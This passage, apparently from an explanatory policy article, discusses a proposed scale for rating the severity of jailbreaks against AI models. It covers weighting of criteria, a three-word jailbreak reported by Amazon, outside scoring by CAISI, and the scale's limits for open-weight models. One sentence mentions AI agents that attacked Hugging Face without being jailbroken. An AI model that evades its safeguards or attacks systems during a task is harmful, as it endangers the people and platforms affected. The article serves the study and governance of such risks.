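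The two jailbreaks have the same total score, and multiplying their scores gives 25 for both. Any formula that weights the four criteria equally will rate them the same, though almost anyone would worry more about the second. Counting capability gain and breadth twice gives 14 for the minor case and 22 for the severe one. Two companies that chose different weights would report different severities for the same jailbreak.

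Amazon's finding would score much like the minor case if Anthropic's tests are right. The request was three words long, news reports soon made it public, and weaker models could do the same work. But an official who scored capability gain by what the technique might lead to, rather than what it had produced so far, would have given it a higher score. The two sides could have used the scale in June to identify where they disagreed, though it would not have settled who was right.

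A jailbreak's score would also fall once a competitor released a similar model, because capability gain is relative to other available tools. Developers have an interest in low scores for their own products, which is a good reason to have CAISI or another outside body do the scoring. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations at once for the most severe class of jailbreaks, but officials would still have to decide at what score they could demand a recall.

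Other companies may not use the same scale. OpenAI wrote in September that it was working with industry partners on "a common jailbreak rating system", and it is unclear whether this is the same project as Anthropic's.

Even a scale for scoring jailbreaks that everyone accepted would cover only part of the risk. No user had jailbroken the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there would have been nothing to score. The scale would also be of little use for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards instead of working around them.
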